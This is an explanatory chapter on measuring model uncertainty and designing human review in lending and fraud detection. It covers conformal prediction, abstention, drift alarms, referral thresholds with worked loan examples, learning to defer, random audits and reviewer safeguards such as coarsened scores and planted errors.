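### Prediction intervals

A 90% *prediction interval* for an insurance claim, such as €3,000 to €40,000, shows how wrong a single forecast of €10,000 might be. The insurer can check such intervals later, because about nine claims in ten should fall inside their intervals. If only seven in ten do, the intervals are too narrow.

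This catches false precision about amounts, but it doesn't show how bad the tenth case can be. JPMorgan's value-at-risk figure in 2012 was in effect one end of such an interval, and it didn't indicate how large losses beyond that point could be. An interval is also only as reliable as the model that produces it, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake showed.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals or sets of possible outcomes from a model's past errors, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims* (2026) explains how to use it for claim amounts. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) sets out a simple version for yes-or-no outcomes, which a lender could use to predict default.

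1. Set aside some loans with known outcomes that the model did not train on. Here there are nine, of which seven repaid and two defaulted.
2. Score each loan as 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The seven borrowers who repaid had predicted default risks of 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, so their scores are 0.02 to 0.30. The two defaulters had predicted risks of 40% and 25%, so they score 0.60 and 0.75.
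3. Choose how often the set should contain the true outcome, say 80%. With nine loans, take the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 from the bottom, which is 0.60.
4. For a new applicant, keep every outcome with a score of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 40%.

An applicant with a 10% default risk gets the set {repay}, and one with a 70% risk gets {default}. An applicant with a 45% risk gets {repay, default}, which means the model can't separate the two outcomes at 80% reliability. Requiring 90% would produce more sets with both outcomes.

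On average, the prediction set will contain the true outcome at least 80% of the time. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states that this guarantee requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. Loans from before and after a recession are not exchangeable, and neither are approved borrowers and the full range of applicants.

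Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the average across all cases, not to each kind of case. Only one of the nine loans has an outcome outside its set, and it is a default, which the model had rated at 25%. When defaults are rare, as fraud is, the sets can miss most of them while the average stays high. A lender can reduce this problem by setting separate cutoffs from past defaulters and past repayers, but it needs enough defaults to do so.

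### Abstention

A model *abstains* when it gives no answer because its confidence is too low. A bank can then send the case to a person, though how many cases it should send depends on what errors and reviews cost.

Abstention catches errors a model is unsure about, so it depends on an accurate measure of confidence. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on choosing the correct legal ruling from a list. When the list contained no correct ruling, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with average confidence of 91%. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many wrong picks, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that cutoff.

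A firm can also gauge a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, but this misses errors that the model makes consistently. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions about company filings, then asked each question eight more times. When all eight new answers agreed with the first, the answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

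Software that reads a model's internal activity can find some of these errors. With Qwen3-8B, Wang's version caught 45% of all errors when it flagged 20% of the answers for review, whereas flagging the same number at random would catch 20%. It worked less well when trained on one set of financial questions and used on another. A bank can't use this method with a model it reaches only through a supplier's service, because the bank can't see the model's internal activity.

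A firm can automate little with a weak model, whatever cutoff it chooses. Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated how many questions Qwen3-VL-8B could answer without exceeding a given error rate. On the easiest test, the best method let the model answer 94% of the questions if a bank accepted errors in 20% of the answers, and 50% if it accepted errors in only 5%. On a broader test, the figures were 31% and 11%. The researchers set these cutoffs using the correct answers, so a bank would probably do worse on new questions.

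### Drift alarms

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how those cases turn out. Lenders often track changes in the inputs with the *population stability index*. For each group of applicants, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of new ÷ old, then adds up the results for all groups. If the share of applicants earning under €30,000 rises from 50% to 60%, and the share earning €30,000 or more falls from 50% to 40%, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04. Lenders usually treat anything below 0.1 as minor.

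This alarm works before any loan goes bad, but it misses a rise in defaults among applicants who look the same as before. It can also go off when a new branch brings in different customers whom the model assesses well.

Alarms that compare predictions with outcomes measure calibration directly, but only once the outcomes are known. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tested one that detected a gradually spreading change in 96% of trials, after an average of 1,919 cases. A card company could collect that many in minutes, but a small lender might need years. The alarm also goes off if calibration improves, and it won't catch a model that was overconfident from the start and stays that way.

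After an alarm, the bank still has to decide how to respond. In the credit model studied in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), the ranking held up while the default rate moved away from the predicted probabilities. In such a case, the paper recommends considering recalibration before retraining the whole model.

### Rival models

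A bank can run a second model on the same cases and look closely at those where the two disagree. This can catch a coding mistake or a quirk of one model. The second model can be very simple. In *CredWise*, a comparison with the average default rate was enough to show that the raw probabilities were poor.

Two models can also be wrong together, especially if both learned from the same approved borrowers. In Sánchez's test of six language models, at least four failed on 47% of the questions that any of them got wrong under the original grading, and on 14% under the provisional regrading. Li and colleagues found that models' forecasting errors tended to be large on the same events, with an average correlation of 0.62. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster gets a surprising event wrong. Still, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence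 than agreement between independent experts.

### Source checks for generated text

A firm can trace each statement in a credit memo or research note back to a document. Software can look up a revenue figure in the company's filing, repeat the calculation and reject the statement if the numbers differ. *VeriFin* (2026) did this for answers from six language models on three sets of financial questions, and found no errors among the accepted answers that it could assess. But the number of correct answers it accepted varied widely. On one set of questions, it accepted only ten correct answers from each of two small models, which is too few to establish that the check is reliable.

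Sánchez distinguishes a citation from what he calls a receipt. A model can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, so a person or a separate program needs to open the document and find the passage. If the checker is another language model, it can flag correct work as wrong. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) gave language models financial statements from large American companies, some with errors added, and a checklist of accounting relationships to test. In nine of 14 test runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements as faulty.

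Source checks catch invented figures, wrong calculations and unsupported claims. They are much weaker at catching omissions, because every line of a memo can be accurate even if the memo leaves out a lawsuit that should have stopped the loan. They also can't correct a false source, such as a forged payslip that the model quoted accurately.

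## Which cases should go to a person?

*Referral* means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system decide it automatically. It is worthwhile when the review is expected to save more through better decisions than it costs. In lending, the cases worth referring are usually those in a middle band of risk. The width of that band depends mostly on how well the reviewer can tell good borrowers from bad ones that the model rates the same. Fraud researchers have built systems that also choose which reviewer gets each case, but have tested them mainly on simulated analysts.

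### A worked example

Suppose a bank earns €800 on a good loan, loses €6,000 on a default and pays €50 for a review. Its reviewer approves 70% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones. If p is the probability of default, the bank's average result per application is:

- automatic approval: 800 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p = 800 − 6,800p
- automatic rejection: 0
- review: 0.7 × 800 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 6,000 × p − 50 = 510 − 2,960p

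Automatic approval makes money when p is below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. Without a reviewer, the bank would approve everyone below that cutoff and reject everyone above it. Review does better than automatic approval when p is above about 7.6%, and better than automatic rejection when p is below about 17.2%.

| Default risk | Approve automatically | Reject automatically | Review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
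| 5% | €460 | €0 | €362 | Approve |
| 10% | €120 | €0 | €214 | Review |
| 11.8% | €0 | €0 | €162 | Review |
| 15% | −€220 | €0 | €66 | Review |
| 20% | −€560 | €0 | −€82 | Reject |

This reviewer isn't especially good, since she turns away 30% of good borrowers. She is still worth €162 per file at the cutoff, where approval and rejection are equally good for the bank based on the model's estimate. At a 5% risk, she would lose the bank money even if she worked for free, because the bank would lose more from the good loans she rejected than it would save from the bad ones she stopped.

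Now suppose she copies the model, approving everyone below 11.8% and rejecting everyone above. The bank would have made the same decisions without her, so she adds only the €50 cost, and no file is worth sending to her. Her record across all applications might still look respectable, because the model she copies approves most good borrowers and rejects many bad ones.

The bank therefore needs to measure how often she approves good and bad borrowers with similar scores. At the cutoff, each percentage point by which her approval rate for good borrowers exceeds her rate for bad ones is worth about €7, so she needs a gap of just over 7 points to cover her cost.

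### Chow's reject option

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an item. Engineers call this the *reject option*, which is unrelated to rejecting a customer. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. For a yes-or-no question, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise declines. With c at 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If c were above 0.5, picking the more likely answer would always have a lower expected penalty than declining.

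Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every referral, however good the reviewer is. In the loan example, a perfect reviewer would be worth the €50 cost for any default risk between about 0.8% and 94%, so the bank would refer almost everyone. The actual reviewer is worth it only between 7.6% and 17.2%. Halving the cost of her time would widen that range only slightly, to between 6.9% and 18.1%. A bank that wants more from human review should therefore focus on what its reviewers can find out before it tries to reduce their cost.

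The amount at stake also matters. If the loan, the profit and the loss were all five times as large and a review still cost €50, the band would run from 6.5% to 18.6%.

### When there are too few reviewers

So far the bank could always buy another review for €50. On a busy day it can't, so it should rank the files by expected saving and work down the list until its reviewers run out of time. If some files take much longer to review than others, it should rank them by expected saving per minute of review.

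If the reviewers only have time for files where a review gains more than €100 after its cost, the band shrinks to between about 10.2% and 13.9%. Files at 9% or 15% then get an automatic decision, even though a review would gain more than it costs.

Staffing for the average day won't solve this. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a review system on two days of European card payments. On average, people had to review 46% of payments. The share was 35% or less in half of the simulated hours, but people had to review every payment in at least one hour in twenty.

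Some cases can wait instead. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Three analysts who used it on live alerts for a month suggested spending a few weeks monitoring risky accounts with only small transactions, because they often showed clearer signs of trouble in that time. A bank can't do this with an instant payment, which it has to release or stop within seconds.

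### Learning which reviewer to ask

*Learning to defer* extends the referral rule to a team. The system learns from past decisions which reviewers are good at which cases, and refers a case when a reviewer is more likely than the model to get it right.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and a second estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge it correctly. Both give more weight to the more expensive kind of error. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. Many earlier methods needed every analyst to have judged every case, which few banks could afford.

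A third program shares out each batch of cases within each analyst's limit. It has to consider the whole batch at once. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each, and these are their chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

A is better than B at both cases. If the system assigns the cases in order, it gives case 1 to A and leaves case 2 to B, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises the average to 1.80.

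Some researchers train the fraud model and the referral system together, so that the model specialises in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this in practice. If several analysts are off sick, the model has to decide cases it was trained to leave to them.

### Tests on simulated fraud analysts

Testing these methods properly requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases, which are expensive to collect. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset that instead uses 50 simulated fraud analysts, who judge bank account applications. The applications are also artificial, but are based on real ones. Some analysts mostly follow the fraud model's score, some look at only a few facts, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. Each can handle a limited number of cases per batch, and in some tests half the team is absent.

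The researchers compared three methods. Simple referral declines the applications with the highest fraud scores, sends the next highest to analysts at random and accepts the rest. The other two predict each analyst's errors, but one assigns cases one by one and the other plans the whole batch together. The table shows each method's error score when analysts could take up to half the cases and nobody was absent. Lower scores are better, and a missed fraud counts about 19 times as much as a wrongful rejection. The model alone scored 918.

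| Team | Simple referral | Best analyst, case by case | Best plan for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Follow the model's score | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Look at few facts | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Biased against older customers | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Referral reduced costs in every case, but choosing which analyst received a case often gave worse results than picking one at random. With the mixed team, simple referral did best in every condition the researchers tested. They suspect the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. Planning the batch worked better with teams whose behaviour was easier to predict. Under simple referral, the analysts who mostly followed the model's score helped least, as the loan example would suggest.

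Alves and colleagues report that, with teams of nine simulated analysts, the 2024 method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The gain over random assignment ranged from almost nothing to 19%, depending on how many applications the system flagged and how costly each kind of error was. When wrongful rejections cost the least, the model did worse than chance at ranking cases by how likely analysts were to be right.

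In a later paper, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues confirmed that results depend on the team, finding that the ranking of methods changed considerably with the analysts available. They also report that their simulated analysts resemble real experts in how consistent they are and how often they agree. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that real analysts make mistakes a system could learn to predict.

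No published study yet seems to have tested learning to defer with real fraud analysts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) used real people's answers, but they came from online workers sorting pictures. A bank that wants to try learning to defer should first check with its own staff that it beats simple referral.

### A test with real people

The best test of the basic rule on real people is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). In it, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true while seeing GPT-4o's estimated probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI.

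The average combined cases with very different results. When the AI's estimated probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide the cases it was confident about and people should decide the rest. In a second experiment with new participants, this arrangement was the most accurate, and showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they were given made no detectable difference.

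People probably helped because they could look things up online, which this version of GPT-4o could not do. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still refer some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. A lender whose model improves should therefore expect to refer fewer files, unless its staff can obtain facts that the model can't.

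### Thresholds set on wrong probabilities

The referral rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it goes wrong if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose the model in the loan example estimates risk at half its true level. The bank would automatically approve some loans that lose money, and it would also waste reviews. For example, it would send a file rated at 10% to the reviewer, although the true risk is 20% and the bank should have rejected the file without paying for a review.

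*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. A bank could similarly use past results to set its lower and upper thresholds at the scores where human review and automatic decisions earned the same amount.

The bank only has to know which side of a threshold a file falls on, so the model's probabilities need to be accurate only near the thresholds. If the model rates a 2% risk as 4%, the decision doesn't change, because both figures are below 7.6%. Calibration tests should concentrate on files near 7.6% and 17.2%.

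Thresholds that work today can also fail when fraud tactics or economic conditions change. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should then change how it refers cases. Their methods estimate how unfamiliar the current cases are and choose the referral policy accordingly. In fraud detection tests, these methods outperformed existing ones.

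### Confident errors and random audits

A referral rule sends people the cases a model is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. The fraud model in the FiFAR tests caught 57.9% of frauds at its chosen threshold. If analysts saw only the applications it flagged, as is common, the bank would accept the other 42% of frauds unreviewed. The same thing happens in computer security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that closes reports of suspicious emails when it judges the emails harmless, so that analysts don't have to review them.

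Random audits address this problem. People also investigate a random sample of the firm's automatic decisions. Because the model's confidence doesn't affect which decisions are chosen, the sample includes confident errors in proportion to how often they occur.

The rarer the errors have to be, the more audits a firm needs. If it wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of its automatic approvals are fraudulent, and the audits find no fraud, it needs 149 audits (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.02), rounded up). For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. It needs more if it finds any fraud, or if it tests several thresholds and keeps the best.

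Deng uses such audits to decide how much a fraud model may do alone. The software may approve payments below a certain score only if the audits show, with enough confidence, that fraud among them is under a set limit, and analysts handle the rest. On one day of online shopping payments, the limit was 2%, and 6,643 earlier audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%, which was still under the limit, so the software was allowed to approve payments. It approved 2,777 and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Fraud among the approved payments was 1.5%.

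Audits take up the time that automation was supposed to save. On the same payments, with a three-day wait for results, the total workload was lowest when the firm audited 10%:

| Share of payments audited | Share of all payments that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The firm lacked the evidence to automate much when it did too few audits, and auditing became the main job when it did too many. The best audit rate was higher for the other kinds of transaction that Deng tested.

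Old audits may not reflect today's fraud. Deng proves that no audit of past cases can guarantee the current error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast that rate can change. Allowing for fraud among approved payments to rise by up to 0.05 percentage points a day cut the share of online payments that the software could handle from 84% to 5%. A firm that learns about fraud weeks late may therefore be unable to justify much automation, however good its model looks.

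Deng ran these audits on public datasets that already contained the right answers. Real analysts would miss some frauds, which would make the software look safer than it is. Audits are also less informative for rejected loans, which have no outcome to check.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

The loan example assumed that the reviewer approves 70% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones whatever files the bank sends her, but those rates may change. If a steady run of difficult files tired her until she approved 65% of good borrowers and 50% of bad ones, review would be worth its cost only between about 10.1% and 13.4%. A bank that kept using the old band would lose money on most of the files it referred at either end.

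*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that people perform equally well all day. In its tests with simulated reviewers whose performance varied with workload, sharing cases between people and the model still beat using either alone. But a system that keeps sending cases to its best analyst may worsen her performance by adding to her workload.

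If the system gives the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, she may also look worse than she is, because her error rate may rise above that of a mediocre colleague with easy files. Under random assignment, analysts get similar mixes of cases, so a manager can compare their error rates. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and produces decisions that can help retrain the system as people change. Random audits could supply these cases and would also let analysts keep seeing ordinary applications.

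### Customers on either side of the line

In the loan example, a good borrower with a predicted risk of 7.5% gets automatic approval. At 7.7% she has to wait for a review and has a 30% chance of rejection. At 17.3% the bank turns her down without a review. A difference as small as that between 7.5% and 7.7% may come only from when a credit bureau updated its records. The rule also covers only the bank's money, so it leaves out her wait and the work of finding documents.

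This unfairness can affect some groups more than others. The lending model that Coots and colleagues audited overestimated the risk for women, and such a model would send more creditworthy women to review or reject them outright. In the FiFAR tests, the fraud model wrongly rejected honest applicants in one age group about three times as often as in the other, and the group rejected more often was usually people aged 50 or over. Simple referral to the mixed team widened the gap slightly, and referral to the biased analysts widened it to between four and five times. Assigning cases by predicted errors mostly kept the gap narrower than simple referral did, but with the mixed team it also let more fraud through.

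A bank can check whether its threshold is in the right place by comparing borrowers just below 7.6% with those just above. These borrowers are almost the same, so if the threshold is right, both groups should earn the bank about the same per application after the cost of review. If the reviewed group earns less, the threshold is too low, and if it earns more, the threshold is too high. The bank would learn more by choosing at random which files near the threshold to review.

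## What helps reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

In a field experiment, loan evaluators corrected some of the mistakes made by an accurate model, and they were better at choosing what to correct when they could see the reasons for its recommendations. Simplifying a model's score also improved loan specialists' decisions, but mainly because they followed the model more often. The evidence for most other safeguards, such as making reviewers decide before they see the model's advice, comes largely from outside finance or is missing.

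### Simpler scores

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether loan specialists decide better when they see only which side of a cutoff a risk score falls on. They call this *coarsening*. The traffic light in HIIG's case study is a coarse score with three levels.

Showing a reviewer less detail about a model's score can help if she gives her own opinion too much weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and a model that uses the same file and much more data estimates 55%. If she averages the two, she gets 47.5% and rejects the applicant. If she instead sees only that the score is above 50%, and knows that such applicants repay 75% of the time, her average rises to 57.5% and she approves.

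Coarsening can also backfire. Suppose her own estimate is 20% and the model's is 95%. With the exact score, the average is 57.5% and she approves. With the coarse score, it is 47.5% and she rejects. Whether coarsening helps overall depends on how common each situation is.

The cutoff matters too. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff is usually close to the point where someone who had only the model's score would switch from rejecting to approving. Their experiment paid the same 10-cent bonus for a correct approval as for a correct rejection, so that point was a 50% chance of repayment. For the bank in the referral example, it would be a default risk of 11.8%.

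In autumn 2024, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each judged 50 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They judged ten applications with each kind of help:

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
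| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% cutoff beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after allowing for differences between the applications. It also saved about three seconds per application. The other two cutoffs did about as well as no AI, so a bank that picks its colour bands by intuition may gain nothing from them.

Following the model every time would have produced 82% correct decisions. The specialists saw only part of the data that the model used, and their judgement added nothing to its score. Coarsening therefore reduced underreliance here, mainly by getting specialists to approve good borrowers they would otherwise have turned down. The experiment doesn't show that coarsening helps anyone catch a model's mistakes, and it could make that harder, because "above 50%" hides the difference between 51% and 99%. Dreyfuss and Hoong were planning further experiments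 in which people know something the model doesn't, for example from an interview.

The 50% cutoff raised accuracy by 9.5 points for male specialists and 2.6 points for female specialists compared with having no AI, although both groups did about equally well without AI. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let specialists choose at the end, 69 picked the exact score, 45 a coarse one and 35 no AI.

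These differences suggest giving each reviewer her own cutoff. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to predict the best cutoff for each of them. Based on these predictions, 55% of the specialists would stay at the 50% cutoff, 30% would move to the 70% cutoff, and 15% would move to the 30% cutoff. This would raise accuracy by a predicted 2.5 additional points, but nobody had yet measured that gain, and the prediction relies on only ten decisions per person for each kind of help.

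*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes a registered trial with 200 to 300 loan staff. Its second stage was to give half the staff a personal cutoff, a quarter the standard one, and a quarter whatever worked best on average in the first stage. The trial was due to end in June 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence on catching mistakes. It describes the same field experiment that ASU News reported. The introduction to the ASU News article says that loan officers decided better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations, but that wording is a little misleading. In the interview that follows, Lu explains that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation and how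 much evaluators knew about the applicant, which made four conditions.

People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain depended on the condition. The algorithm was already very accurate, and Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from fairly few cases where evaluators corrected it. Seeing the factors barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more selective and more often right. Evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

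The most useful trigger was what Lu and colleagues call *self-contradiction*, when the reasons for a recommendation don't seem to fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper even though most of the factors it highlights, such as steady sales and low debts, count in her favour. Noticing this gives an evaluator a specific reason to reopen the file.

Lu and colleagues also found that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results. A bank would therefore probably gain little by setting its reviewers a quota of overrides or telling them to be more sceptical. It might gain more from software that flags recommendations whose reasons conflict.

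A related paper by Lu and Zhang, *1 + 1 > 2?*, has similar conditions and comes from a large Asian microlender. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The lender's staff, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of data | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set | 5.2% |
| People who saw the AI's advice and reasons, with the larger set | 3.1% |

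The smaller data set had 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. The larger one added 60 more, including alcohol purchases, phone use and trips to shopping malls. Evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the larger set and the explanations. Lu and Zhang think this combination made them stop and think, and connect facts they would otherwise have overlooked. The combination also narrowed a gender gap. The AI treated online gaming, which is more common among men, as an important sign of creditworthiness, and evaluators who saw this tended to correct for it.

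Evaluators can also lower a default rate by approving fewer people, and *Better together* doesn't give approval rates. In Lu's account of *The Power of Disagreement*, the main gain was fewer rejections of good borrowers, without significantly more risky approvals, which is reassuring. But the two papers share two researchers and a very similar design, and may draw on the same experiment, so a bank shouldn't count them as independent confirmation. Customers might also object to a lender tracking their trips to the mall.

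### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation can take several forms. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used four of them in a loan approval experiment:

- three similar applicants
- how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction
- a rule that leads to the prediction
- three altered versions of the applicant that would have changed the prediction.

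An explanation of a model's recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation is right. Software can list the facts behind a wrong prediction as neatly as those behind a right one, and a reviewer who reads the list may think she has checked the decision when she has only learned how the model made it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people judged loan applications, then saw the AI's advice and could explore explanations of it. They relied on the AI too much whether the explanations came in a dashboard or a chat, and even more when the chat ran on a language model.

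Explanations are more useful when they make a mistake easy to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check; otherwise, people often didn't check it.

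A loan officer can check "income fell by 40% in March" against a bank statement in a minute, but she can do very little with "spending pattern: +0.3". This may be why explanations worked at the microlender only when evaluators also had a detailed file to compare them with. Before a bank buys an explanation tool, it can ask its officers what document they would open to check a given explanation.

Choosing what to show also matters when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can produce far more text than a reviewer will read. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that selects which pieces of a model's analysis to show. People who saw its selections made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw the pieces in sequence or in ranked order, even when the number of pieces was the same. The participants weren't finance professionals,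 but a lender could try the same approach with long credit memos.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing* design makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants, who looked for ways to cut the carbohydrates in meals. In one version, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so bank staff who choose their own software may avoid the most effective designs.

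In the coarsening experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong usually asked loan specialists for their own estimate before showing them the AI's score, but skipped this step in a random minority of cases. Asking first made no systematic difference to the final decisions, and neither did showing the score before the application. But these specialists already relied on the AI too little, so there was little overreliance for a first estimate to prevent.

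Deciding first takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before the software helps her. It could also make underreliance worse if she then defends her first answer. A bank could limit the extra time by hiding the score on a random tenth of files until the reviewer has recorded a decision. That wouldn't protect the other nine-tenths, but it would keep her in practice and show how often she changes her mind after seeing the score.

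### Pay and accountability

A reviewer has less reason to check a model as it gets more accurate. Suppose checking a file takes effort she values at €1 and always reveals any mistake. If the model is wrong on 10% of files, she needs a bonus of more than €10 per mistake found to make checking worthwhile. If it's wrong on 2%, she needs more than €50. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions overall because people stop making an effort. He then tested this with 181 recruiters in the résumé-screening study mentioned earlier.

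Bonuses for correct answers can help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In the maze experiments, people overrelied less when the bonus was larger. But a bonus for every override would encourage false alarms, so a firm would need to reduce the bonus when a reviewer overrides a correct output, and it often can't tell which outputs were correct.

Making officers answer for defaults had mixed effects at the Chinese small-business lender. In Chan's experiment, people judging real $10,000 loans tended to avoid explanations when their bonus depended on repayment, but less so if the explanations were purely financial or hid the borrower's demographics. A bank might therefore get its officers to read more explanations by leaving out race and gender, but the officers would then be less likely to notice a model's bias.

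An easier way to hold reviewers accountable is to ask them to justify their decisions, including decisions to accept the model's output. A firm could ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions and have a colleague read them. The colleague should ask what the reviewer checked, since "the model's score was low" isn't a reason to think the score was right.

### Workload limits and rotation

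A reviewer with 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. The specialists in the coarsening experiment took less time than that, but their applications contained only a few facts. If a real check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 42 files a day, so a manager who assigns 200 has in effect decided that most will go unchecked.

Officers at the Chinese lender added less value in their busiest hours, which suggests that workload matters, though the cases arriving then may also have been different. No published experiment seems to have tested a workload limit on finance reviewers. Cutting each reviewer's load from 200 files a day to 42 would require nearly five times as many reviewers, unless the firm refers fewer cases.

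Rotating reviewers between tasks keeps them from spending months approving the same kind of output. But a reviewer who is new to a task may not know what normal output looks like. One of the teams that missed Citigroup's alerts in 2022 was covering for another desk. A firm that rotates reviewers should probably keep at least one experienced person on each queue.

### Training

Telling reviewers how accurate a model is does not ensure that they use it well. Before the coarsening experiment, specialists practised on ten applications and learned how many they had got right. They also learned what share of borrowers repay, how accurate the model was and how to read its scores, and they could look this up again at any time. When they saw the exact score, their accuracy was still 12 points lower than the model's would have been alone.

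Dreyfuss and Hoong summarise earlier research on training people out of biases in judgement. Most of it suggests that training works only if it is very extensive, like a course in statistics, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. Some short courses have reduced particular biases, such as the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Overall, the research suggests that a general talk on automation bias is unlikely to help a bank's reviewers much. Practice on the bank's own loan files, including ones where its model was wrong, seems more promising because it teaches reviewers what the model's mistakes look like.

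A guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends assessing staff to make sure they have absorbed their training.

### Planted errors

AESIA also recommends planting errors to test reviewers. The AI system's supplier builds in a "forced error" mode that produces some wrong outputs, and the firm using the system records whether its reviewers notice them. In one of AESIA's examples, software that helps officials award aid to families suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right amount. A lender could similarly show an officer a green light on a file whose payslips contradict the income on the application form.

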